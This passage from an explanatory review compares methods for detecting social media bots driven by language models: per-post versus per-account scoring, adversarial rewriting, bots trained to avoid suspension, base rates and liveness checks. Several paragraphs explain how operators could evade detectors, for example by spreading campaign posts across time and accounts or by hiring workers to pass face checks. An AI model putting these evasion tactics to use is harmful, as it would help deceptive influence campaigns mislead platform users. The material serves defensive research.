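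The method then failed on ordinary accounts, flagging 815 of 1,986 random ones (41%). The researchers inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, too few for averaging to correct the classifier's errors. The classifier gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60. OpenAI later withdrew it because it was unreliable.

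### From one post to twenty

In 2026, Trokhymovych and colleagues tested detectors on fox8 again, this time with better training data. They started from 73,521 messages by 6,326 real users in 17 languages and had two language models write a replacement for each message in the style of its author. They trained detectors on the pairs, then tested them on held-out pairs and on fox8, which was not in the training data. The table shows ROC-AUCs for some of these detectors and for two built by other teams.

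| Detector | One message, their own data | One post, fox8 | Whole account, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT (no training) | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det (trained on other data) | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Hand-built language features | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (neural network) | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| mBERT (neural network) | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The neural networks were excellent on text from the two models they had been trained on but mediocre on single posts by real bots. Averaging the scores of an account's posts recovered most of the lost performance. With 20 posts per account, the best detector already reached about 0.97.

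Averaging works because the errors partly cancel. If post scores followed bell curves and were independent of each other, 20 posts at 0.72 each would give about 0.995. The actual 0.97 is what ten independent posts would give, and the 0.989 for whole accounts matches only about 15, although the bots averaged 131 tweets each. Posts by one person are evidently not independent. Someone who writes stiffly does so every time, so a longer record does not make that person look less like a machine.

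Several results from the team's own data suggest that detection will become harder. XLM-RoBERTa's ROC-AUC was 0.961 for text from the larger of the two models and 0.978 for text from the smaller one. Text that drew on the imitated user's earlier conversations was harder to detect than text that did not (0.953 against 0.986). The score was 0.920 for messages of up to 50 characters and only 0.733 for Chinese. Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that fox8 is an easy test, since its bots date from 2023 and revealed themselves. They advise against automatically banning accounts based on their detector.

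### Where TRACE-Bot's accuracy comes from

TRACE-Bot uses GPT-2, an older language model, to encode the profile text. A small neural network processes profile counts, the compressed action sequence and two sets of scores for machine-written text in the account's posts. The detector summarizes these scores by their average, spread, highest and lowest values, and by the share of posts above a threshold.

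It classified 98.5% of the fox8 accounts correctly, and 97.5% of those in BotSim-24, a collection of genuine users and of bots that researchers ran in a simulated environment. The researchers also trained it on one kind of data at a time:

| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Action sequence only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
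| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The detector did as well or better when it ignored the posts. Its profile data includes the creation date, follower counts, biography and account settings. In fox8, the humans came from four datasets that other researchers assembled years before the bots appeared, so their profiles may differ from the bots' for reasons unrelated to automation. In BotSim-24, the bots' profiles are artificial. The high overall scores are therefore weak evidence of how well content reveals a bot.

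The figure for posts alone is more informative, and it is modest. This may be partly because one of the two text detectors is FastDetectGPT, which did poorly on fox8 in the tests by Trokhymovych and colleagues. But the bots in both collections had no reason to avoid such detectors.

### When operators rewrite the posts

Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested general-purpose language models as bot detectors against an attacker who could change only the text of the bots' posts. The models judged whether an account was a bot from its profile data and all its collected tweets. The test used 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20.

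The accuracy of the best detector, based on Llama, fell from 91% to between 81% and 89%, depending on the type of rewriting. The accuracy of one based on Gemma fell from 89% to between 57% and 64%. Since the human accounts had not changed, we can work out what share of the bots each detector caught. Gemma caught 87% before the rewriting and about 23% to 36% afterwards. Llama caught 99% before and 80% to 96% afterwards, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the humans.

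Orenstein and Birman attacked the text because, they argue, it is easy to fake and profile data is hard to fake. Gemma's collapse shows that giving a detector profile data is not enough if it relies on the text. Katyal's combined detector relied more on account history, and its performance barely dropped when its content measurements changed.

The detectors' accuracy also changed without any attack. When the researchers repeated the original test about six months later, Llama's accuracy was 85% and Gemma's 79%, perhaps because of updates to the models. Llama's accuracy fell almost as much over that time as it did under some of the attacks. A system that combined several models and defences kept about 86% accuracy under attack, with a false positive rate of about 13%.

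### Finding a campaign from unreliable scores

A detector can also pool scores across accounts. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (*Lost in Transformation*, 2023) found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign if it spread a large amount of artificial text at the same time. Grimme (*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, *PLOS ONE*, 2026) extends this to posts grouped by user, by topic and by time.

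The method first scores each message for signs of AI writing, then looks for users, topics or periods where high scores cluster. Grimme generated messages with GPT, inserted them into real streams of posts and compared several detectors. RoBERTa, a neural network for text, did best, and pooling its scores revealed clear patterns from the inserted campaigns.

Suppose a detector flags 70% of machine-written messages and 10% of human ones. A topic that attracts 1,000 human messages an hour then produces about 100 flags an hour, give or take ten. If a campaign adds 100 machine-written messages in one hour, the count rises to about 170, far outside that variation. Adding ten messages would produce only about seven more flags, too few to distinguish from the usual variation.

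An operator could therefore spread the 100 messages over a week, an average of less than one an hour. If only five accounts post them, grouping by user still works, because each account would have about 14 flags on its 20 posts, compared with about two for a person. If 100 accounts post one message each, neither the hour nor the user stands out, and grouping by topic helps only if the topic is small. To avoid detection by all three groupings, the operator needs more accounts and loses the sudden burst that could push a topic up a trending list.

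Combining the scores of many messages therefore shows what a single message cannot, as long as the individual scores are better than guessing and the campaign concentrates its posts somewhere. Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity, but there was no list of true campaigns to check these findings against. A high score also shows at most that a model wrote the text, and people use models to translate or polish their own posts. Three-quarters of the accounts that Yang and Menczer sampled in their search for ChatGPT's stock phrase were probably human.

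### How long a detector has to watch

The fox8 results allow a rough estimate of how much patience can buy. In that test, 20 posts were worth about ten independent ones, and the whole record about 15. If the same held for bots that are harder to recognise, the ROC-AUCs would be:

| One post | 20 posts | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (fox8, measured) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
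| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

I extrapolated the lower rows by assuming bell curves. They suggest that about 20 posts provide most of the evidence in an account's wording, and that another year of posts would not make a detector reliable if it is barely better than guessing on each one. An account that posts twice a day reaches 20 posts in ten days, while one that posts once a week takes nearly five months. Trokhymovych and colleagues' comparison of two models implies that newer bots will tend to move down the table unless detectors keep training on newer text.

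Links, hashtags and word counts now provide little evidence except against careless spammers. Repeated text still exposes crude campaigns, often within days if a platform compares accounts. Slips such as the refusals posted by fox8 accounts take around a hundred posts to find, and they stop appearing once the operator filters them out. A sudden change of style or subject can indicate a new owner, but the detector needs posts from before and after the change. COMPA's minimum of ten earlier posts is a reasonable guide.

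Contradictions in an account's life story would take the longest to detect, probably many months, because people seldom state facts about themselves. They are also the flaw that a stored persona removes most easily. A long, consistent record is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it, and it gets weaker each year, but an inconsistent record is still a reason to look more closely.

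## How well the signals hold up on live platforms

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from labelled test sets, each made up of a few thousand accounts that researchers collected in one period. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on bots that use language models and reports detection above 98% in some tests and evasion rates of up to 29.6% in others. These figures apply to a live platform only if its accounts behave like those in the test set and bots are about as common there.

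### Twelve years of promotional bots

Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025), in *Bots Don't Sit Still*, followed 2,615 Twitter bots that mostly advertised things such as products and jobs. They scraped up to 3,200 of each bot's latest tweets, 2.8 million in all, and counted ten features for every year from 2009 to 2020. Nine features rose, while the number of languages fell slightly. Tweets with web links grew fastest, by about 22,400 a year, followed by tweets with pictures or video (17,900). Repeated text, replies and emojis rose more slowly.

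These are totals for all the bots, so they would rise if more bots were active in later years, even if no bot changed its habits. The cap of 3,200 tweets also skews the totals toward later years, because a busy account's latest 3,200 tweets are all recent. The two statistical tests are largely inconclusive with only 12 yearly values. One could not rule out drift for any feature, and the other could not rule out a constant average for eight of the ten.

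The comparison between generations of bots is better evidence, since much of it uses averages per account.

| | First active 2009–12 | First active 2013–16 | First active 2017–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, retweets and replies per account | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Replies | Rare | More common | More common |
| Languages per account | 3.91 | 4.41 | 3.08 |
| Pictures | Few | More | Most |
| Video | Almost none | Some | Slightly more |
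| Most hashtags in one post | 57 | 59 | 206 |

The correlations between features changed too. Alzahrani and colleagues examined 153 pairs of features, such as whether posts with several hashtags also had pictures. They found a moderate correlation in 45 pairs for the first generation, 84 for the second and 113 for the third. A detector that had learned the 2012 correlations would have been out of date by 2020.

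Bots that stayed active for nine to twelve years posted less and repeated themselves less than bots that lasted up to four years, perhaps because Twitter suspended frequent, repetitive posters sooner. In this sample, the bots that looked most human by age also had some of the least suspicious posting habits.

The study included no human accounts and ran no detector, so it can't show how much accuracy any detector lost.

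### Why a detector goes out of date by itself

Not all of these changes were attempts to evade detection. Twitter added video, and ordinary users also began to post more pictures and emojis. A detector learns how bots and people differ at one point in time, so a change in either group's behavior can make it less accurate.

Suppose a detector built in 2012 flags accounts with pictures in more than a fifth of their posts as probable bots, because 40% of bots and 2% of people post pictures that often. If 30% of people do so by 2020, the rule still catches 40% of the bots, but its false positive rate has risen from 2% to 30% without anyone trying to evade it.

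Account age becomes a weaker signal as uncaught bots get older. The human accounts in Katyal's data were 2,420 days old on average at the start of 2018. Any bot opened before about April 2020 that the platform never caught is now older than that. A detector that kept its 2018 cut-offs would treat such a bot's age as typical of a human.

Retraining on current accounts corrects the cut-offs, but it needs current accounts with reliable labels.

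### Test sets that give the answer away

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested whether detectors score highly because of how researchers gathered the accounts. They replaced the complex detectors with decision trees that ask at most four yes/no questions in a row. The trees came within ten percentage points of the best published accuracy on nine of ten Twitter test sets, and within five points on seven of them.

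| Test set | What the rule asks | Accuracy | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Has the account tweeted the word "earthquake"? | 98% | The humans came from a project on detecting natural disasters |
| TwiBot-20 | Does the account have a verified badge? | 82% | The collection started from well-known users, and verified accounts automatically counted as human |
| caverlee-2011 | Up to two questions, one of them about the creation date | 91% | Few of the spam accounts were more than a month old when the collection began |

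The caverlee-2011 result shows that account age can score highly partly because of how the data were collected. The researchers attracted the spammers with decoy accounts over about eight months from December 2009. Active spam accounts were probably young at the time because Twitter kept suspending them, but the exact age cut-off is specific to that dataset and period.

The TwiBot-20 result weakens some of the evidence that links help detect bots. In the comparison by He and colleagues, checking only whether an account has the verified badge works better than any detector without a graph neural network, and comes within about five points of the best graph-based one. That rule would probably do much worse on current accounts because X now sells the badge.

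The labels are also doubtful, because people assigned most of them by looking at accounts. Hays and colleagues cite research in which people tended to mistake accounts with opinions opposed to their own for bots.

### Moving a detector to new accounts

If the datasets captured general differences between bots and people, a detector trained on some of them would work on the others. For each of ten datasets, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all the others and tested it on that one. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans cleared, which is 50% for guessing. The detector scored between 52% and 62% on seven of the datasets. It scored 77% to 84% on the other three, which Hays and colleagues attribute to accounts shared between datasets or similar collection methods.

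These detectors used only four counts (followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships), so the experiment shows that profile counts transfer badly. It did not test creation dates, timing or synchronised actions.

In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bots on a small research platform. The software controlling the bots had learned by trial and error to gain influence while avoiding suspension. It could change how they posted, followed and liked, and activate reserve accounts. Detectors trained on older Twitter datasets classified 39% to 56% of the accounts correctly. The published percentages are consistent with a test on 156 accounts, 80 of them bots. On such a test, labelling every account a bot would be 51% accurate.

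Training on accounts from the same platform raised one detector's score from 47% to 72%, but another's only from 56% to 61%. Much of the failure therefore came from testing the detectors on unfamiliar accounts. The experiment had no ordinary bots for comparison, so it can't show how much the adaptation added.

The team also retrained the detectors every day to compare sources of fresh labels. With correct labels, F1 scores rose by up to 17.4% by the fifth day. When the detectors learned from their own most confident predictions, the change ranged from a gain of 2.9% to a loss of 6.8%. Reports from the human participants often worked as well as correct labels, although on some early days they made one detector worse. Platforms already receive such reports, so they are a plausible source of labels.

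### BotSim-24

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) created BotSim-24, a test dataset with labels that are certain. They combined 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 bots that ran on GPT-4o mini in a simulated copy of six news forums. The bots had human-looking activity counts and wrote posts and comments in context. The researchers then trained and tested the same types of detector on BotSim-24 and on older datasets.

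| What the detector uses | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity numbers (best of four) | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Posts only | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Posts and profile numbers | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Links, posts and profile numbers (BotRGCN) | 86.8% | 89.9% |

In BotSim-24, 66% of the accounts are human, so labelling every account human would be 66% accurate. The detector that read only posts scored lower than that, and the one that combined posts with profile numbers scored barely higher.

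BotRGCN's advantage comes partly from a flaw in the simulation. Qiao and colleagues had collected the human posts beforehand, so no human replied to a bot, and a graph neural network can learn this pattern. When they reversed randomly chosen links to imitate such replies, accuracy at first fell. The pattern is somewhat realistic, since links from humans to bots made up only 0% to 14.7% of all links in the three Twitter samples they checked. But the links in BotSim-24 are replies to posts and comments, so the result is weak evidence about follow or friendship links.

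Links added less on the real Twitter datasets. The best detector that used only profile numbers came within about one point of the best graph-based detector on TwiBot-20, two points on MGTAB-22, and three on TwiBot-22.

TRACE-Bot's 99.0% from profiles alone is far above the 77.5% here, perhaps because it also reads the invented biographies.

All the detectors in the table were trained on BotSim-24, so the figures measure how far these bots differ from people. An older detector that hadn't been trained on them might do worse. Bu and colleagues ran a stricter test by training detectors on TwiBot-22 and testing them on simulated bots, including those from BotSim.

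### When bots are rare

Katyal's history-based detector caught 88.2% of bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans, in data where 43% of accounts were bots. If p is the share of bots, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots is

(p × 0.882) / (p × 0.882 + (1 − p) × 0.034)

For 100,000 accounts, this gives:

| Share of bots | Bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
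| 43% | 37,926 | 1,938 | 95% |
| 5% | 4,410 | 3,230 | 58% |
| 1% | 882 | 3,366 | 21% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row applies. Hays and colleagues note that Twitter said bots made up less than 5% of its monetisable users, while Elon Musk, then negotiating to buy the company, said the share was much higher.

The false positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from 14 mistakes among 416 humans. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 5.6%. If 1% of accounts are bots, 31% of flags would be correct at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate.

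If 1% of accounts are bots, a detector can wrongly flag only about one human in 2,100 for 95% of its flags to be right. At that rate, a test with 416 humans would usually produce no false flags, so it could not distinguish this detector from one that wrongly flags several times as many humans.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured how Botometer's performance changes when bots are a smaller share of accounts. They used five collections with 4,134 accounts in total, about 40% of them bots. Most were easy cases, such as members of parliament and self-declared bots. When they resampled the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.85, but a second measure, roughly the share of flags that are correct averaged over all thresholds, fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

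SynchroTrap's result avoids this problem. Reviewers confirmed 99% of the accounts it flagged on the live platform, so that figure already reflects how rare such accounts were there. This is stronger evidence than any ROC-AUC from a balanced test set, though it covers only large groups that acted together.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for a particular group than it is on average. Suppose a detector flagged every account younger than 1,429 days (3.9 years), the average age of Katyal's bots. If the humans' account ages followed a bell curve, it would flag about 9% of them overall, but everyone who joined in the past 3.9 years. Real detectors combine age with other signals and do better, but no study described here measures a false positive rate for newcomers.

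People who post little are harder to classify because they leave less evidence. Katyal split the test accounts into four equal groups by number of posts and calculated a ROC-AUC for each. The history detector ranked 4.3% of bot-human pairs wrongly in the least active group and 0.4% in the third group. The content detector ranked 21.8% and 9.1% wrongly. These are ranking errors, not false positive rates. The nearest thing to a false positive rate comes from the fox8 study, where a text classifier flagged 41% of random accounts. Many of the flagged accounts had hardly any tweets.

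Heavy users can look automated. Social Fingerprinting, for example, misclassified some frequent retweeters. In Katyal's most active group, the history detector ranked 2.1% of pairs wrongly, five times the rate in the third group.

Language also affects accuracy. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used Botometer's language-independent score to compare the same 928 bots with American and with German politicians. The ROC-AUC was 0.93 for the Americans and 0.77 for the Germans. Since the bots were the same, the whole difference came from German politicians getting more bot-like scores. A German politician scored higher than a bot in about 23% of pairs, compared with about 7% for an American.

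### One operator with one budget

No published study appears to test links, history, timing and content against the same bot operator with the same budget. The evasion experiments usually changed only one kind of signal. Katyal altered content, the digital DNA simulation altered the order of actions, and Bu and colleagues altered links and interactions. The bots, platforms and years also differed, so the drops in detection performance can't be compared across experiments.

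The BotSim-24 results come closest to a direct comparison, because the researchers tested the same bots against detectors that used different signals. But they did not measure how much effort or money each disguise took, and no detector in the comparison used only timing or only account age.

A fair test would give an operator a fixed sum, say $1,000, to spend on any mixture of disguises, and then measure both detection and lost reach. That sum would have bought 1,000 four-year-old Twitter accounts in 2015, or between about 20,000 and 200,000 followers in 2011. Posting on a human schedule would have been free, but it would have reached fewer people.

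### What outsiders can still see

In early 2023, Twitter ended free access to the interface that researchers used to collect profiles and posts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had relied on it in 2019 to score thousands of accounts daily for three months. Katyal, writing in 2026, had no current labelled accounts to work with.

Anyone can still see an X profile's recent posts, join date and username changes. Researchers can also still collect posts on a large scale. The study of Chinese-language spam covered hundreds of millions of posts up to March 2026.

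Long histories are harder to study in retrospect because suspended accounts and deleted posts disappear from public view. Alzahrani and colleagues warn that data collected years later may contain too many cautious bots and too few reckless ones.

Some of the most useful evidence was never public, such as the refused friend requests the Renren detector used and the IP addresses SynchroTrap used, so outsiders can't repeat those tests. Hays and colleagues add that platforms keep their removal systems secret and may have reasons to misstate how many bots they have.

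### What platforms do with a suspect account

X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced in July that the company had removed 42,000 accounts for automated replies and fake engagement (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). X also posted updates on the campaign for 24 hours (Montti, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, 2026). The total does not show how many such bots remained or how many of the removed accounts belonged to people.

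In October 2026, X added a "liveness check" for accounts whose activity suggests a bot. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that the user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead.

A second check of this kind can make up for a weak first one. In the table's row with 5% bots, the detector flags 4,410 bots and 3,230 humans. If 98% of those humans passed the check and 90% of the bots failed it (both rates are invented), the platform would suspend 3,969 bots and about 65 humans, so 98% of its suspensions would be right. All 3,230 people would still have to prove they are human. Some might refuse to send a video of their face, or have no suitable device, and they would be counted as bots.

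The check also adds labor to an operator's costs, because a person now has to appear whenever X suspects an account. If each check took a minute, a paid worker could cheaply do 1,000 of them in about 17 hours. One person might be able to pass the check for many accounts unless X compares the videos. Passing shows that a person was present at that moment, but software may still write all the posts.

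According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, the company may ask for a similar video selfie, or an ID, if it suspects that someone has accessed an account without permission. If the user agrees to facial recognition, software compares the face with the photos on the profile. This could expose a hijacker or a buyer, but only if the profile has pictures of its original owner. It would not expose a bot whose operator opened the account and used their own photos from the start.
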